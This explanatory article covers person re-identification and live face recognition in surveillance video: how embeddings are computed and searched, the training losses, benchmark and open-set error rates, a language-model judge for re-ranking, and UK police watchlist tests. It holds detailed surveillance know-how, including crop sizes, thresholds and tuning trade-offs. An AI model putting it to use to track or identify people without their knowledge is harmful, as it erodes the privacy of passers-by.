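# Re-identifying people in surveillance video: how faces, bodies, gait and device signals are matched, and what it costs in privacy

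## What it means to match a person across cameras

Person re-identification, or re-ID, is the task of finding the same individual in images from different cameras, or from one camera at different times, without needing to know who that individual is. An airport or a shopping centre may run hundreds of cameras whose views do not overlap, so anyone walking through appears in separate short clips. Re-ID software links the clips by turning each image of a person into a list of numbers and looking for similar lists. *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a standard survey of the field, treats this as a search problem in which the software starts with a picture of one pedestrian and looks for other images of the same person. Re-ID has since become a feature of ordinary products, including camera models that Hanwha Vision released in 2025.

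Re-identification also has a second meaning, which often causes confusion. In writing on privacy, it means linking anonymised data back to the person it describes, such as working out which patient a nameless hospital record belongs to. In computer vision, it means matching sightings of the same person, as when software finds the same red coat on two station platforms, though it may not have the passenger's name. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) points out this difference. The short form re-ID refers to the computer-vision sense.

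### Following, matching and naming

Following a person within one camera's view is the easiest task. A detector draws a box around each person in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes across frames by position, movement and appearance. Consecutive frames are a fraction of a second apart, so people move little between them and the tracker can rely heavily on position. It assigns each person a number, such as "person 17", that applies only to one camera and one visit. If person 17 walks out of view and returns ten minutes later, the tracker will normally assign a new number.

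Recognising person 17 on another camera is harder, because position no longer helps much unless someone has measured how the cameras' views fit together. Most systems track people on each camera separately and then work out which numbers belong to the same person, as *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) describes. One common method pairs up the tracks from two views so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. Another, hierarchical clustering, merges the tracks that look most alike into groups. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's *Optimize Processes for Large Spaces with the Multi-Camera Tracking Workflow*, the software detected 34 objects in the sample streams and matched them to six people. The only identity it gave each person was a number, called a "global ID".

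Naming a person in a video requires information from outside it, such as a passport photo, a staff list or a police record, but re-ID does not. *Multi-year long-term person re-identification using gait and HAR features* describes the task as linking observations of one individual across time and space, regardless of the person's true name. However, a single match to a named record can put a name on every sighting already linked to that person. If the software has wrongly merged two people in similar uniforms, even a correct face match will put one person's name on the other's movements.

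### From video to a list of candidates

Preparing a system means collecting video, drawing boxes around the people in it, labelling which boxes show the same person and training a network on the result. The system then runs the same few operations on every passer-by. Hanwha Vision's *Similarity Search* (2026) describes these operations in unusually concrete terms.

The camera detects a person and picks the best frame based on sharpness, the detector's confidence and how much of the person is visible (more than 70%). It then crops that frame. If the crop is at least 43 by 130 pixels for a whole body, or 60 by 60 for a face, a neural network in the camera computes an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person's appearance. The camera sends the crop, the time, an object number and the embedding to the server that manages the video. In the company's sample data, a face embedding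 has 257 values of two bytes each, so a million faces would fill about half a gigabyte, which is too little for storage space to be a reason to delete any.

*Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, calls the picture a sample and the numbers that software extracts from it a feature. A feature stored for later reference is a template, and creating a template and associating it with a person is enrolment. In a re-ID system, anyone who walks past a camera can be enrolled without signing up, because the gallery, the collection that operators search, consists of the stored embeddings of everyone the cameras caught well enough. Hanwha Vision's server software can search every camera the operator has access to, as far back as the site keeps its data.

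Nguyen and colleagues point out that in most such systems, a person becomes searchable only when their embedding is added to the index, the data structure that the search runs on. This matters for later attempts to limit the harm, because this kind of search will not find someone whose embedding is never added, even if they are plainly visible in the video.

A search starts from a query, usually a crop that the operator clicks on. The software compares the query's embedding with every embedding in the gallery. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, writes the similarity of a query image I and a gallery image G as

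s(I, G) = 1 − d(f(I), f(G))

where f is the network that computes the embedding and d is a distance. A common choice is to compare the directions of the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and training (of which more under clothing and body shape) pushes the network to give one person's images nearly the same direction. The match is never exact, even between two pictures of the same face, and for that reason the ICO warns against treating the outcome of a comparison as a matter of fact.

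Depending on what the operator wants, the software can sort the gallery by similarity and show the top results, leaving the decision to a person, or it can return only the candidates that score above a threshold, possibly none. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, which tests face recognition, calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". Hanwha Vision's software does both, sorting the results by confidence and giving the operator a sensitivity setting that cuts off the list.

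### When the person may not be in the gallery

A closed-set search assumes the person in the query is somewhere in the gallery. That suits a detective who already knows the suspect walked through the station and only needs to find the right clips. An open-set search allows for the person being absent, so the software has to determine whether there is any match before it can identify which one. Liao, Mo and colleagues (2014), in *Open-set Person Re-identification*, split the task into these two steps and called them detection and identification. *Person Re-identification* (2016) expresses the difference as one added condition, that the best match counts only if its similarity exceeds a threshold h.

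Scanning a crowd for a few wanted people is an open-set search, and nearly everyone who passes should produce no match. Unattended tracking of shoppers is also an open-set search. According to *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings of retail stores* (2025), the system must either assign each new image to an existing identity or create a new one. If the match threshold is too low, the system merges two shoppers into one trail, and if it is too high, the system splits one shopper's trail into several.

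### How researchers score a match

Closed-set studies mostly report two measures, rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision (mAP). Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries whose top result is the right person. mAP also takes account of the other correct images. For each correct image in a query's ranked list, precision is the fraction of results up to and including that image that are correct. The average of those fractions is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all queries.

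Suppose the gallery holds two images of the person in the query, and the software ranks them first and fourth. At rank one, 1 of 1 results is correct; at rank four, 2 of 4 are. The average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, and the query counts as a rank-1 success. If the second image drops to rank fifty, average precision falls to 0.52, but the query is still a rank-1 success. If the two images instead rank second and third, average precision is about 0.58, higher than 0.52, but the query is a rank-1 failure. Rank-1 is more useful to someone who needs one good lead, and mAP to someone who wants to find every image of the person.

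Neither measure uses a threshold, so neither can count false alarms. Open-set tests report two error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. "Identification" here means searching a gallery of many people, whether or not it holds any names. NIST's iris recognition evaluation, *IREX 10*, explains that testers fix FPIR and compare systems on FNIR because raising the threshold lowers FPIR but raises FNIR. It treats the rank-one hit rate as relevant where a human reviewer will always look at the candidates.

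Test rules also affect reported accuracy. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) puts 3,000 of its 5,319 test identities on a watchlist, and by default it counts a search as successful if the right person scores above the threshold anywhere in the top 20. The same system would miss more often if only its top match counted.

### Why a high closed-set score says little about a crowd

*Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for the same models. One test uses LTCC, a set of images in which people change clothes, with 75 people in the test portion. CAL, a model designed to depend less on clothing, ranked the right person first in 74.4% of queries. For the open-set test, the researchers enrolled a random 80% of the people, treated the rest as strangers, and set the threshold so that 1% of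 the strangers' searches returned a match. CAL then missed 59.7% of the enrolled people.

A better closed-set score does not reliably go with a better open-set score either. Yao and colleagues combined the same four models using two different rules. An earlier rule, QME, reached 80.7% rank-1 accuracy in the closed-set test but missed 60.7% of enrolled people in the open-set test. Their own rule had almost the same closed-set accuracy, 80.5%, but missed only 31.1%.

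The percentages are imprecise. LTCC has 493 queries, so a fifth of the people account for roughly a hundred searches, and a 1% false positive rate means about one false match. As a result, the miss rate for the new rule has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten random draws. Yao and colleagues note that such datasets have too few strangers to test very low false positive rates. But this imprecision is much too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of score.

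A ranking only compares scores within one search, so the right person just has to outscore the other candidates by any margin. A threshold applies the same cutoff to every search, which causes trouble because some enrolled people look enough like everybody else that strangers regularly score high against them. A threshold strict enough to reject those strangers also rejects genuine matches. When Yao and colleagues rescaled each enrolled person's scores by how strongly other people resembled that person, the miss rate on another dataset, CCVID, fell from 19.1% to 11.0%.

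In a large crowd, false matches can far outnumber true ones. Suppose 50,000 strangers and ten people on a watchlist pass a camera, and the system searches the watchlist once for each person. At a 1% false positive rate and a 60% miss rate, it would return about 500 false matches and four true ones.

Liao and colleagues called the open-set problem "largely unresolved" in 2014. *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020) criticised benchmarks for rewarding ranking ability and steering research towards it. Meanwhile, closed-set scores kept rising, and *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) described the usual benchmarks as almost saturated. Some developers now include the open-set task in training. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), for example, leaves some of the people in each training batch out of the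 practice gallery.

### What the software can match on

Everything so far applies whether the embedding describes clothes and build, a face or a way of walking. Radio signals from a phone can also link sightings, but they match a device rather than a body. The cues differ most obviously in range. Under Hanwha Vision's minimum crop sizes, a 4K camera with a 90-degree view gets a large enough body crop of a person 1.7 metres tall out to about 25 metres, but a large enough crop of a face 16 centimetres wide only out to about 5. A longer lens increases both distances. The software will compute an embedding within these distances, but it won't necessarily work well.

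| Cue | Distance | How long it stays stable | Can the person change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and body | About 25 m on the camera described | Clothes: until the next change. Build and height: months to years | Clothes easily, build and height hardly |
| Face | About 5 m on the same camera, more with a long lens | Years, with slow ageing | Hardly, though a mask or a turned head hides it |
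| Gait | Farther than a face, but needs video of several steps | Possibly years; shoes, loads, injury and tiredness alter it | In part, with effort |
| Radio signals from a phone | Often tens of metres from a receiver, with no line of sight | Minutes to the life of the phone, depending on the signal | Yes, by switching the radio off or leaving the phone behind |

How useful a cue is depends heavily on the footage. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the face recognition model AdaFace reached 94.0% rank-1 accuracy on CCVID, but 25.0% on a second video collection and 18.5% on LTCC. Body models did far better than AdaFace on the last two.

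## Matching people by clothing and body shape

A body crop from a surveillance camera shows mostly clothes. At Hanwha Vision's minimum body crop size, an adult's face is about 12 pixels wide, and the person may be facing away. A network that matches such crops therefore learns to rely heavily on clothing, even though it isn't explicitly trained to.

### How the network learns

Developers train the network on images labelled by person, usually with several images of each person from at least two cameras. Most combine two losses, which are numbers that measure how badly the network did on some images. Training adjusts the network to reduce these losses.

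The identity loss treats re-ID as a quiz with a fixed list of answers: which of the people in the training set does this image show? Following Balasubramanian, for one image with embedding z that shows person y, it is

L_ID = −log [ exp(w_y · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z / τ) ]

Here w_j is a list of numbers that the network learns for person j, the sum runs over everyone in the training set, and τ is a constant that controls how much of the probability goes to the highest-scoring person. The fraction in brackets is the probability the network assigns to the right person. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%.

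Developers discard the classifier after training and keep only the embedding, because the people who later walk past the cameras are not in the training set. Training the distances between embeddings directly also helps, because a search uses those distances. The triplet loss does this with three images: an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same person, and a negative n that shows someone else.

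L_triplet = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

The margin α sets how much farther the negative must be from the anchor than the positive is. Suppose the anchor is a woman in a red coat seen from the front, the positive shows her from behind on another camera at a distance of 0.50, and the negative is a different woman in a red coat at 0.45. With a margin of 0.30, the loss is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.35. If training moves the distances to 0.35 and 0.60, the negative is farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin, so the loss is 0.05. At 0.35 and 0.70 the loss is zero, and this triplet no longer changes the network. The full training loss is L_ID + λ L_triplet, where λ sets the weight of the triplet loss.

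Most triplets are too easy for the network to learn anything from. A typical training batch has 16 people with four images each, which gives 64 × 3 × 60 = 11,520 possible triplets, and in most of them the stranger looks nothing like the anchor. Many developers therefore pick the hardest triplets, such as the one with the two red coats. *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (Li, Gong and Zhang, 2026) drops the triplet loss and compares each image with a stored summary of every person in the training set, not only those in the batch.

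Some networks also compare bodies one part at a time. The survey by Asperti and colleagues describes an influential design that divides the network's internal map of the image into six horizontal stripes and trains a separate identity classifier on each. Fixed stripes work badly when someone bends down or the detector cuts off their feet, so later designs learn to locate the body parts.

CLIP-ReID, the model behind most of the cross-site figures below, starts from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million images paired with text. Re-ID datasets label each person only with a number, so CLIP-ReID has to learn its own text descriptions. *An Investigation of the Domain Gap in CLIP-Based Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Naldi and Fiorilla, 2025) describes the two stages of training. The first stage keeps CLIP fixed and learns a few artificial words for each person, which fill the gap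 in "A photo of a … person". The second stage keeps those words fixed and trains the image network with the identity and triplet losses, plus a third loss that pulls each image towards its own person's description.

### Re-ranking and travel times

Re-ranking reorders the first list of results using the distances between the gallery images. In the simplest form, the software runs a second search with the top result as the query. This can bring up images that look more like the top result than like the original query, such as a back view of someone the query shows from the front.

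*VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) describes k-reciprocal encoding as the standard way to re-rank matches without further training. It favours a candidate image if the candidate is among the query's k nearest images and the query is among the candidate's. An image of a stranger in a similar coat may be close to the query but closer to many other images, in which case it drops down the list.

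Re-ranking mainly helps find the rest of a person's images. On the benchmark MSMT17, CLIP-ReID's mAP rises from 73.4% to 86.7% when developers add re-ranking, camera information and a finer division of the image, while rank-1 accuracy rises only from 88.7% to 91.1%. Re-ranking still depends on the original embedding, so if the embedding puts images of a person in two different outfits far apart, those images' neighbours will be wrong too.

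Camera layout gives evidence that does not depend on appearance. If two cameras are 300 metres apart, a person seen on the first would have to move at 54 kilometres an hour to appear on the second 20 seconds later, so the software can discard that match however similar the coats are. One method in the survey by Asperti and colleagues estimates how likely each time gap is for a given pair of cameras and combines that with visual similarity. It also smooths the probabilities so that a correct match is not ruled out when someone walks unusually slowly or stops on the way.

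This only works if the cameras' clocks agree, and the time gaps learned at one site are of little use at another. It is also much less useful over long periods, because almost anyone could have got from one camera to the other within a week.

### Why benchmark scores are near the ceiling

Three image collections account for much of the published evidence.

| Benchmark | People | Cameras | Images | Time span and setting |
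|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK03 (2014) | 1,360 or 1,467, depending on the version | 6, each person on 2 of them | 13,000 to 14,000 | Hong Kong campus, span not usually given |
| Market-1501 (2015) | 1,501 | 6 | 32,668 | Outside a campus market in Beijing, span not usually given |
| MSMT17 (2017) | 4,101 | 15 | 126,441 | 180 hours of video in total, indoors and outdoors on a campus, in varied weather |

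A fourth, DukeMTMC-reID, uses 85 minutes of video from each of eight cameras at Duke University, and hardly anyone changes clothes in that time. Tests on all four mostly involve matching two images of the same outfit.

On the Market-1501 benchmark, CLIP-ReID ranks the right person first in 95.5% of 3,368 queries and misses about 150. A newer model, PromptSG, reaches 97.0% and misses about 100. Some of the remaining errors are hard for anyone to avoid because Market-1501 includes different people who look almost the same.

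The usual test is also easy because the images come from the same cameras as the training images, although they show different people. The network has already learned from those cameras' viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and it may rely on them. *Unleashing the Potential of Pre-Trained Diffusion Models for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* shows heat maps of a CLIP-based model's responses to images of several similar-looking people from Market-1501. The model responded mostly to the background and very little to the bodies.

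### What happens on new cameras

A cross-site test measures how a model trained on one collection performs on another. This is closer to a buyer's situation, since a new installation rarely has thousands of labelled images from its own cameras. Balasubramanian tested CLIP-ReID this way after training it on MSMT17. The model scored 66.2% mAP on MSMT17, 50.6% on Market-1501, 39.8% on CUHK03 and 7.9% on a collection of celebrity photographs.

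There are reasons to be careful with this paper. It says its supervised models were trained on MSMT17, but one of them, OSNet, scores 3.4% on MSMT17 and 83.6% on Market-1501, which suggests that it was trained on Market-1501. The scores for CLIP without any re-ID training are suspiciously low, at 0.5% or less on Market-1501. The conclusion gives the supervised models' score on the celebrity photographs as 5.8%, but the results table gives 7.9%. The author works for a vendor, MoiiAi.

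The CLIP-ReID row, however, is well supported. *Unleashing the Potential of Pre-Trained Diffusion Models for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Sensors*, reports results for a similar CLIP-based model with the same training set, and they are close to those in the row except on CUHK03. Li and colleagues' newer model does better on unfamiliar cameras, but its accuracy still drops considerably there.

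| Trained on MSMT17 (mAP, %) | MSMT17 | DukeMTMC-reID | Market-1501 | CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ReID, tested by Balasubramanian | 66.2 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 39.8 |
| CLIP-based model in *Sensors* | 70.4 | 57.1 | 51.0 | 32.7 |
| MUVA, by Li and colleagues | 72.2 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 40.2 |

The celebrity score has no such check, and it reflects two difficulties at once. The collection contains press and street photographs rather than surveillance images, and it was designed to test changes of clothing. So 7.9% is a poor guide to performance on another set of security cameras.

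A peer-reviewed study by Asperti, Naldi and Fiorilla tested CLIP-ReID, trained on Market-1501, on images from six working security cameras in an airport. Its mAP fell from 89.6% on Market-1501 to 20.0% on the airport images, where its top result was right in only 22.4% of queries. It scored 38.6% on CUHK03 and 38.9% on ENTIRe-ID, which comes from 37 public internet cameras on four continents. Every face in ENTIRe-ID is blurred, so the model matched people in that dataset by their bodies and clothes alone.

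The network's design greatly affects accuracy on the airport cameras. A version of CLIP-ReID built on ResNet-50, an older type of network, scores 89.8% on Market-1501, slightly better than the version above. On the airport cameras it scores 4.8%, while the version above scores four times as high. A buyer who compared the two only on Market-1501 would miss this difference.

More varied training images help up to a point. When Asperti, Naldi and Fiorilla added the airport images to the Market-1501 training set, mAP rose by between 3 and 7 points on the three collections that the model had not seen. Adding DukeMTMC-reID as well gained at most 0.4 points on CUHK03. Li and colleagues had more success by analysing body parts separately. Their model scored 51.9% on Market-1501 using the whole body, 56.7% with the legs added, and 59.5% with the head and upper body added too.

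Developers can also make a system less accurate at new sites by tuning it for the cameras it was trained on. Random erasing, a common training technique that covers part of each image so that the network learns to cope with obstructions, usually raises scores on familiar cameras by a few points. In earlier tests that Asperti, Naldi and Fiorilla cite, it lowered scores on unfamiliar cameras by about as much.

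Rank-1 accuracy drops less. Li and colleagues' model ranks the right person first in 82.7% of Market-1501 queries, although its mAP is 59.5%.

### When people change clothes

A network trained on images in which each person always wears the same clothes is likely to learn to identify people partly by their clothes. If someone seen in a coat later appears without it, the network may wrongly match them to another person in the gallery who is wearing a similar coat. The remaining cues are body shape, hair, gait and, if visible, the face.

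Researchers have tried three main approaches to matching people who change clothes. The first removes clothing information from the embedding during training. DIFFER, for example, uses text descriptions to separate features that belong to the person from features that do not. The second generates training images or embeddings in which the same person wears different clothes or takes a different pose, so that clothing no longer reliably identifies the person. The third uses cues that remain when clothes change, such as three-dimensional body shape, skeletal movement or the face. SapiensID does this with a single model for faces and bodies, trained on a very large collection of images from the web.

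None of these models is best on every dataset. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues compare published results on two clothes-changing collections, LTCC and PRCC. SapiensID reaches 72.6% mAP on PRCC but only 17.8% on LTCC, while DIFFER reaches 64.7% on PRCC and 31.6% on LTCC. The researchers take this as a sign that the two models use different cues and so make different mistakes, and they built a system to exploit that difference.

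### A general-purpose model as the judge

The system adds a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It uses Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, without training it for re-ID. The model would be far too slow to compare a query with every image in a large gallery, so it receives only a shortlist.

DIFFER and SapiensID first search the gallery separately. If their top results show the same person, the system keeps SapiensID's ranking. If they disagree, it merges the top eight images from each, removes duplicates and sends the shortlist to the vision-language model along with the query. The model is instructed to compare body shape, build, skin tone, gender and apparent age, and to use clothing style only when unsure. It returns a ranking of the candidates.

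The test used CHIRLA, a collection recorded over seven months in an office with seven cameras. Its 22 participants changed clothes between sessions. *CHIRLA* (2025) reports that all of them gave informed consent. No publicly released re-ID model has been trained on the collection. Two of its four scenarios match people within one recording session, and the other two match them across different days.

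| Scenario | Sessions | People searched for | People in the galleries | DIFFER, rank-1 | SapiensID, rank-1 | With the judge, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reappearance | Same | 21 | 21 | 54.2% | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Multi-camera | Same | 19 | 19 | 52.7% | 61.3% | 76.1% |
| Multi-camera, long-term | Different days | 11 | 19 | 42.6% | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Long-term | Different days | 10 | 13 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 46.9% |
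| Average | | | | 45.1% | 51.4% | 64.4% |

The judge raised average rank-1 accuracy by 12.9 points over SapiensID alone. Averaging the two models' scores, after putting them on the same scale, reached 55.0%. When the models agreed, they were right 74.9% of the time, and disagreement was a useful warning that a match might be wrong. They disagreed on 60.4% of queries, but the right person was on the merged shortlist in 90.8% of those cases, so the judge usually had a correct answer to find.

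To achieve this gain, the system used roughly 1,500 times as much computation as SapiensID alone, even though it skipped the judge on the 40% of queries where the models agreed. Skipping those queries did not significantly change rank-1 accuracy, but it lowered mAP by 3.3 points because the judge never reordered their lower-ranked matches.

It is less clear what the judge bases its rankings on. In a test with shorter lists, removing the instructions about clothing lowered rank-1 accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is within the noise. Telling the judge explicitly which image was the query added 8.5 points when the images came after the instructions. Swapping the order of the two models' candidates changed the judge's first choice in 18% to 31% of the cases it judged. In one failure, the judge appeared to treat long hair as a sign that someone was a woman, and it moved three correct images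 from ranks 2 to 4 down to ranks 9 to 11.

CHIRLA's 22 people are enough to show that the judge helps on this collection. Every method was tested on the same people, so a person who is hard to recognise counts against all of them. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty by resampling people rather than images, because frames of the same person are not independent tests. The 95% interval for the average gain is 9.3 to 16.8 points, and the gain is statistically significant in each scenario.

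These tests include far too few people to show how often the system would find someone in a crowd. With 13 to 21 people to choose from, a random guess is right roughly 5% to 8% of the time. In the long-term scenario, the system searches for only ten people, and its top result is still wrong more than half the time. A station with thousands of passengers would have many more people of similar build and age.

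The small galleries especially help the shortlist. They average about 60 images in the long-term scenario and about 30 in the others, so a shortlist of up to 16 images can cover a quarter to a half of the gallery, which helps explain why the right person is usually on it. With a gallery of 100,000 images, the judge would often receive a list without the right person.

The test is also closed-set, meaning that every person searched for appears in the gallery. CHIRLA includes queries for people who are not in the gallery, so the researchers excluded them, which removed 1,073 of 2,207 queries in the multi-camera long-term scenario. The judge is instructed only to rank the candidates and has no option to say that none of them matches.

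Even so, the result means more people can do re-ID. The judge is a general-purpose model that anyone can download, and it improved on two specialist systems without any re-ID training.

### From far away and from the air

Distance removes detail whatever the person is wearing. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 challenge on matching people between drone and ground video. The videos show 371 people on seven university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. Drones filmed them from heights of 5.8 to 120 metres and horizontal distances of up to 120 metres, in two sessions for which they wore different outfits.

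Ten teams entered, and the best reached 43.9% mAP and 37.8% rank-1 accuracy in searches from drone video to ground video. The organisers' strongest baseline had 41.6% mAP, so the improvement was mostly in getting the first result right. Matching one drone view to another was much harder, with a best mAP of 20.1%.

The drone's height mattered most. In drone-to-ground matching, the teams' average mAP fell from 33.2% at low altitude to 17.7% at the greatest heights, where a person is only a few pixels tall and little is visible beyond rough shape and colour. Filming from directly overhead rather than at a 30-degree angle lowered mAP by another 3.4 points. Hambarde and colleagues estimated an mAP of about 10% to 15% when great height, long distance and an overhead view were combined.

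## Matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist

A face stays recognisable for years, whatever the person is wearing, so it can link a passer-by to an old police photograph filed under a name. Live face recognition systems scan everyone who walks past a street camera and compare each face with a watchlist of people the operator wants to find. This is an open-set search, meaning that the person scanned may not be on the list, so false alerts matter as much as matches.

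### From the camera to the officer

Every face recognition system relies on detection, alignment, feature extraction and comparison, according to *Face Recognition* by Grother (2026), who works on NIST's tests. As with bodies, a detector draws a box around each face. Alignment means finding landmarks such as the eyes, then rotating and scaling the crop so that the landmarks always fall in the same place. UK police use the term "zone of recognition" for the stretch of pavement where the camera gets usable images of faces. A person takes a few seconds to cross it, so the software can follow the face from frame to frame and choose from several images.

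A quality check should then discard faces that are too small, blurred or turned away, because poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a stranger, and reports that turning the head to the side increases both kinds of error.

The network that computes the embedding is trained on the same identification task as a body-matching network. With the ordinary identity loss, it can do well even when the right person scores only slightly higher than everyone else. This is a weakness in a watchlist search, where one threshold has to work for every face, including those of people the network never saw in training.

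Margin-based training makes the quiz harder. ArcFace, a widely used version, represents each image and each person in the training set as an arrow of the same length, so only the angles between arrows count. If θ_y is the angle between an image and the right person's arrow, and θ_j is the angle to another person's, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(cos(θ_y + m) / τ) / ( exp(cos(θ_y + m) / τ) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(cos θ_j / τ) ) ]

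This is the identity loss with a margin m added to the right person's angle, which lowers that person's score. Suppose an image is 40 degrees from the right person and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so with ArcFace's usual τ of 1/64, the ordinary loss is practically zero and training on this image barely changes the network. With the usual margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, the 40 degrees becomes 69, which has a cosine of only 0.36. The wrong person now scores higher, and the loss is about 8.7. For the right person to score higher again, the image has to come within about 31 degrees of the right person, or the wrong person has to move farther away.

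After training, the software drops the margin. The trained network places images of the same person close together and leaves gaps between different people, which makes a single threshold more workable. AdaFace, the face model whose accuracy varied so much between collections, adjusts the margin to each image's quality, so that training puts less weight on faces too blurred to recognise.

The system compares the passer-by's embedding with every template on the watchlist and keeps the highest score. If that score reaches the threshold the operator has chosen, the system raises an alert. The threshold's scale depends on the product. Grother reports that two current algorithms score the same pair of photographs of John Lennon at about 6,804 and 0.41, and both scores are strong matches.

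An officer then compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person. Grother rates software as far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry. People may do better at ruling a match out, for example by noticing a small feature that appears in only one of the photographs. An officer in the street can also ask for a name or a document, evidence the software does not have.

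The last step is deletion. Under the UK police rule, as Sims describes it in the trade magazine *Security Matters*, the system deletes a passer-by's data immediately if there is no match and keeps data from a match for up to 24 hours. An ordinary re-ID system, by contrast, keeps everyone's embedding.

### Searching after the event

Retrospective recognition starts with a picture of an unknown person. *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), an Alan Turing Institute workshop summary, describes how officers in London's Metropolitan Police take a face from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a crime scene and search for it in a gallery of custody photographs. The software flags a potential match if the score exceeds a threshold. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* also lists an "operator initiated" use, in which an officer photographs someone and searches with that picture.

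An investigator has time to look through a ranked list, so the software might return the eight most similar faces whatever their scores. If the person sought is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate for such searches at 100%. The reviewer then has to reject all eight to avoid a misidentification.

Investigators can also change the threshold after seeing the result. In Grother's example, a search using Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, returns nothing at a threshold of 45 but two leads at 42. The leads may still be useful, but they are weaker evidence than a match at the original threshold.

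### Missed people against false alerts

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90% of those 10. That gives 9 true alerts. If one in 10,000 of the other people sets off a false alert, there are also about 10 false alerts, so an alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the rate is one in 50,000, there are only about 2 false alerts, and 9 of the 11 alerts are correct. But if only one person in the crowd is on the watchlist, even this lower rate produces about two false alerts for each true one.

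The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, measured detection and false alert rates in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, in which 401 extras, actors and police cadets who had volunteered each walked past the cameras about ten times among ordinary crowds. This gave 3,988 chances to recognise them. To measure detection, the testers put the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist with about 180,000 custody images. They then removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the same video again to measure false alerts.

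Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts from 48 to 2, while the detection rate fell only about 7 percentage points, from 93.8% to 86.7%.

Police watchlists have far fewer than 180,000 entries, so the laboratory scaled the false alert rates down in proportion. If each comparison with a stranger has a small chance f of reaching the threshold, the chance of at least one false match on a list of N images is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when N × f is small. At a threshold of 55, f is about one in 100 million. List length hardly affects detection, because it matters only when a stranger on the list outscores the right person.

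Applied to the crowd of 100,000 with 10 listed people, the laboratory's rates give these numbers:

| Threshold | Detection rate | True alerts | False alerts, 18,000 images on the list | False alerts, 1,800 images on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 9.4 | 120 | 12 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 9.2 | 53 | 5 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 8.9 | 18 | 2 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 8.7 | 5 | Under 1 |

The last column may overstate the benefit of short watchlists, because it assumes that the same 10 people are still on the list after the police remove nine-tenths of the images. If the police cut the list at random, only about one of the 10 would remain, and true and false alerts would both fall tenfold. A shorter list improves the ratio of true to false alerts only if the police can tell who is likely to walk past. According to Sims, the lists are supposed to contain people the police expect to be in the area.

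Detection rates in ordinary use are probably lower than those in the table. The testers took the volunteers' watchlist photographs on the same day as the video, while a custody photograph may be years old. They also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Some conditions made the test harder, as the weather was bright and several volunteers wore sunhats and sunglasses. The detection rate at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84.2% on one day in Oxford Street to 93.3% on a day at Piccadilly Circus.

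Old police photographs are a particular problem for people who were young at the time. Grother reports a test of Clearview AI's algorithm on border photographs, with 1.6 million people in the gallery. The algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photograph dated from their early teens, ten years before the search. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

### Portraits and street video

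NIST's main test of one-to-many search, in which software compares one face with a gallery of faces, uses still photographs. The largest gallery contains mugshots of 12 million people. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in all the mugshot tests and in matching visa photographs with border photographs, where it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't include error rates.

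Earlier reports indicate how low those rates are. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) puts NEC's miss rate at 0.15%, or about one person in 700. By comparison, the system in the UK street test missed volunteers about one time in nine. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* gives the US company ROC a rank-1 miss rate of just below 0.001% on a gallery of 1.6 million. The percent sign is probably a mistake, because NIST publishes its rates as fractions, and 0.001 as a fraction is 0.1%.

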